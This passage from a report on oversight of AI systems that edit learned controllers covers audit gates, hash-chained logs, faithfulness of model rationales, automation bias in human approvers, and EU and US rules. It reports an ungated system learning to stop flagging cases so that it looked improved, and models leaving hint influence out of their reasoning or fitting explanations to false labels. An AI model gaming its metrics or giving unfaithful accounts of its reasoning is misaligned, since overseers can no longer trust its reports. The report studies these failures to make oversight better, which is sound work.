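Without the gate, the system learned to stop flagging cases. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so most missed cases went undetected and flagging fewer cases looked like an improvement. A controller could fail in the same way if occupants reported every cold room but nobody measured wasted electricity.

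The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than the comparison with the ungated system. Akhtyamov judged harm on cases that alternated with the gate's own test cases and had labels from the same rule, so an edit that passed the gate's cases would almost always pass the others.

The gate also needs up-to-date labels. When the labels on past cases followed the old interpretation, it rejected every proposal, including the exactly correct one, which it rejected 470 times. A person therefore has to write the new interpretation as code and use it to relabel the past cases. If that code is wrong, the gate will select edits that fit the mistake.

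Even with the right labels, the gate was sometimes too strict. In the hardest version of the ownership-chain change, it rejected the correct edit 24 times, and the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. The edit affected so many cases that random errors alone could push it over the 0.5% limit. With a limit of 1%, the system recovered in all 10 runs.

### What a hash chain proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, the function used here, nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

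*hᵢ* = *H*(record *i*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

If someone changes record 7, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 8. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

Akhtyamov successfully verified all 540 logs, which contain 43,814 records in total. Nobody had tampered with the logs, so this shows only that the code writes valid chains. Six arrangements proposed edits, and 540 is six times 90, so the verified logs appear to include those of the arrangement without the gate, which admitted 309 harmful edits. Verification does not check whether the recorded decisions were good.

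A chain has other limits:

- It doesn't show that an entry was true. If a sensor was stuck at 19 °C, the chain preserves the wrong reading.
- It doesn't reveal events that the program never logged.
- Someone with control of the whole log can change record 7 and recalculate every later fingerprint in well under a second.
- Someone can also delete the newest records, because the shorter chain that remains is still valid.

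Operators can guard against rewriting and deletion by regularly sending the log's latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an insurer. A rewritten or shortened log would no longer match the fingerprint that party holds.

Akhtyamov also distinguishes auditing a change from reproducing behaviour. The log identifies the rules before and after each edit, so an auditor can see exactly what changed. But the same rules can produce different behaviour later if the provider updates a hosted model, the settings drift, or a tool returns different data. Reproducing behaviour therefore also requires fixed model versions, fixed settings and stored tool replies. For a learned controller that keeps training, an auditor also needs the policy's weights from the time in question.

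### Complete records of wrong decisions

*RoboLineage* keeps records of policy retraining, the kind of change that Akhtyamov rules out. When a new robot policy is ready, a language model helps prepare a release ticket. The ticket contains a recommendation (deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data), the results of threshold checks, the state of approval, the policy's hash and the version to restore if the release goes badly. The recommendation is only advisory. A linked record identifies the parent policy, the code version and a locked list of the training data.

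These tickets let an engineer trace the policy back to the recordings that trained it. A review layer whose policy keeps learning would need records of both rule edits and training. The experiments tested RoboLineage's mechanisms together, so they don't show how much the tickets alone improve release decisions.

A record can be complete even when the decision is wrong. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) packaged an organisation's written policies as versioned modules, which a small Gemma 4 model applied to 600 test cases. Each module specifies the evidence it needs, when to call a person, what to do if evidence is missing and which fields to log. With the audit component on, every required field was present and every citation referred to a document the system had retrieved. Yet the system chose the correct decision in only 53.8% of cases, so about 277 wrong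 decisions had complete records.

The score is also poor for a task with three possible answers, where always answering "needs review" would have scored 45.3%. Turning on the audit component raised record completeness from 87.4% to 100% but accuracy only from 53.3% to 53.8%. To measure the quality of decisions, an auditor needs to know their outcomes, such as the room temperatures in the month after an edit.

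Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also let coded rules override the model, which raised accuracy to 61.2%. Of the 401 decisions the rules changed, 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. The whole gain came from cases about conflicting policies, where the right answer was always "needs review". In the other 450 cases, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%, so coded rules can be wrong for some of the cases they cover, even though they are easy to audit.

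### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Most of these records include a rationale written by the model. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and a fluent rationale may not be faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

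Models used as judges have the same weakness. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same meaning. They labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, then swapped the labels. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, often adjusted their explanations to match the false labels.

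The size of the change is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance that large would mean the two texts are nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. The study also reports no confidence intervals, and much larger models may behave differently.

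Their remedy is still worth copying. The judge first writes notes that quote specific evidence, and the program locks them. The judge then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. In one test, Tapwal and colleagues showed false labels and then revealed the true ones. Ordinary judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time, compared with 5 to 22% for judges with locked notes. Part of this stability comes from declaring more ties. Simply asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness and style before deciding didn't help much, and it made them more likely to favour padded summaries.

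In a review layer, a model could list the relevant measurements before it receives the proposer's name or the other verdicts. Code could then check each number against the data. This would catch invented evidence but not omitted evidence.

A second language model isn't a dependable check on a rationale. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert in judging whether extracts from human-rights cases justified the outcome. The models' agreement with the expert was fair at best, though the figures are imprecise because there were only 30 documents. The expert judged consistently, while the models often disagreed about the same document.

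A true reason for rejecting an edit can also be bad advice on how to fix it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines refusals that have several independent causes. If a reviewer rejects an edit because it lengthens delays, but would also have rejected it for raising the backlog, an engineer who fixes only the delays will get another rejection.

Engineers can test a stated reason by changing only that factor and rerunning the review. In the solar market, the Auditor's logged reason for cutting the liquidity share was a high violation rate. If it made the same cut with a low violation rate, the high rate wasn't necessary for the decision. The high rate might still have been sufficient, so a second test should keep it and set all other inputs to normal values.

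A model's rationale is therefore useful as a set of claims to check. It can point an engineer to a particular night or sensor, and it may contain a prediction that later data can refute. It also shows what the approver had read. But it is weak evidence of what caused the model's verdict, and it shouldn't count as an extra approval.

### What a human approver can check

In ten minutes, a person can check that a threshold has the right units, compare the old and new values, read the worst test results and ask whether the tests included a frost. They cannot inspect 72,704 weights or watch 300 simulated nights. Approval should therefore cover specific questions the person can answer, and the record should show what material they opened.

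Coded tests can make the workload of human review manageable. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the gate received about 83 proposals per run and admitted one or two. At ten minutes each, reviewing every proposal would take nearly 14 hours, while reviewing only the admitted ones would take about 16 minutes. Akhtyamov didn't simulate human review, so the study provides no evidence of how well people would do it.

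*RoboLineage* timed two human operators reviewing robot recordings in 12 matched sessions of 30 trials each. A session took 59.2 minutes when the operators watched and labelled everything themselves, and 9.4 minutes when language models did the first review and the operators handled the uncertain cases. In a separate test of 500 trials, the system sent 74 to people, who changed 18 of the decisions. If the timed sessions had a similar share of uncertain cases, an operator had four or five to inspect per session, with about two minutes for each.

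The saving didn't noticeably reduce the robots' performance, as policies trained on data selected this way succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% when experts managed the selection. The method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, because mistakes the system makes with high confidence are not sent to a person for review.

People can also follow wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own. The best evidence comes from other fields. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%.

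An engineer who reads "all three reviewers approve" before looking at the tests may be in a similar position. A sensible precaution is to show the engineer the change and the test results and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the models' verdicts. Nobody seems to have tested this with edits to learned controllers.

Planted harmful edits can test the human approver as well as the models, but at one a month, catching all twelve in a year is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%. A longer exercise in a simulator would give a more precise estimate, although approvers may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

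People also need to be able to stop a machine that is already running, even if its release was approved. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places a separate program between a robot's decision-making and its movements to provide checks, rollback and human override. In 1,000 simulated trials, the program blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it reduced how often the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. In those remaining cases, a person would have needed another way to notice the danger.

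### European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, though it doesn't require a hash chain. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is shorter than a 200-night heating season.

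*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Under the amended Act, a learned controller counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its designers meant it to save electricity. A system used only to optimise performance, outside any safety function, doesn't count. A policy that could leave a hospital without heat might therefore count, while one that trims heating costs in an office might fall outside the category.

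Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to industrial robots, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The machinery law is to set equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

The rule on planned changes matters most to a review layer. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether the system meets the law. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

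Akhtyamov argues that a fixed list of possible edits and a fixed admission rule could meet this condition, because the provider can document both before release. That argument would apply well to moving a takeover threshold within a tested range of 16 to 19 °C, but poorly to a new action mask that a language model writes in free text, since nobody could have assessed the mask in advance. It is also unclear whether a frozen policy with changing rules counts as a system that "continues to learn". No supervisor has reviewed Akhtyamov's interpretation.

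The Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An operator who adds a language model that edits an old controller could therefore bring that controller under the rules, if the addition counts as a significant change.

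Companies also lack detailed technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development after two missed deadlines.

### American rules and advice on industrial control

The United States takes a similar approach to medical devices, which would include an insulin controller. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one.

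The agency's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for changes have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan might allow an insulin cutoff to move within a narrow range after specified tests. It would be much harder to write one for a language model that produces new kinds of rule.

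American bank supervisors issued revised guidance on model risk in April 2026. Akhtyamov notes that it excludes generative and agentic AI, and that the supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other partners published non-binding guidance for industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance calls for human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and it advises strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions.

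Letting a model draft an edit is compatible with that advice if coded tests check the edit and an engineer approves it. The advice is harder to reconcile with an Auditor that can replace a controller's safety-relevant action with its own, or with a model that has the final vote on a safety limit, even if that model acts only once a month.
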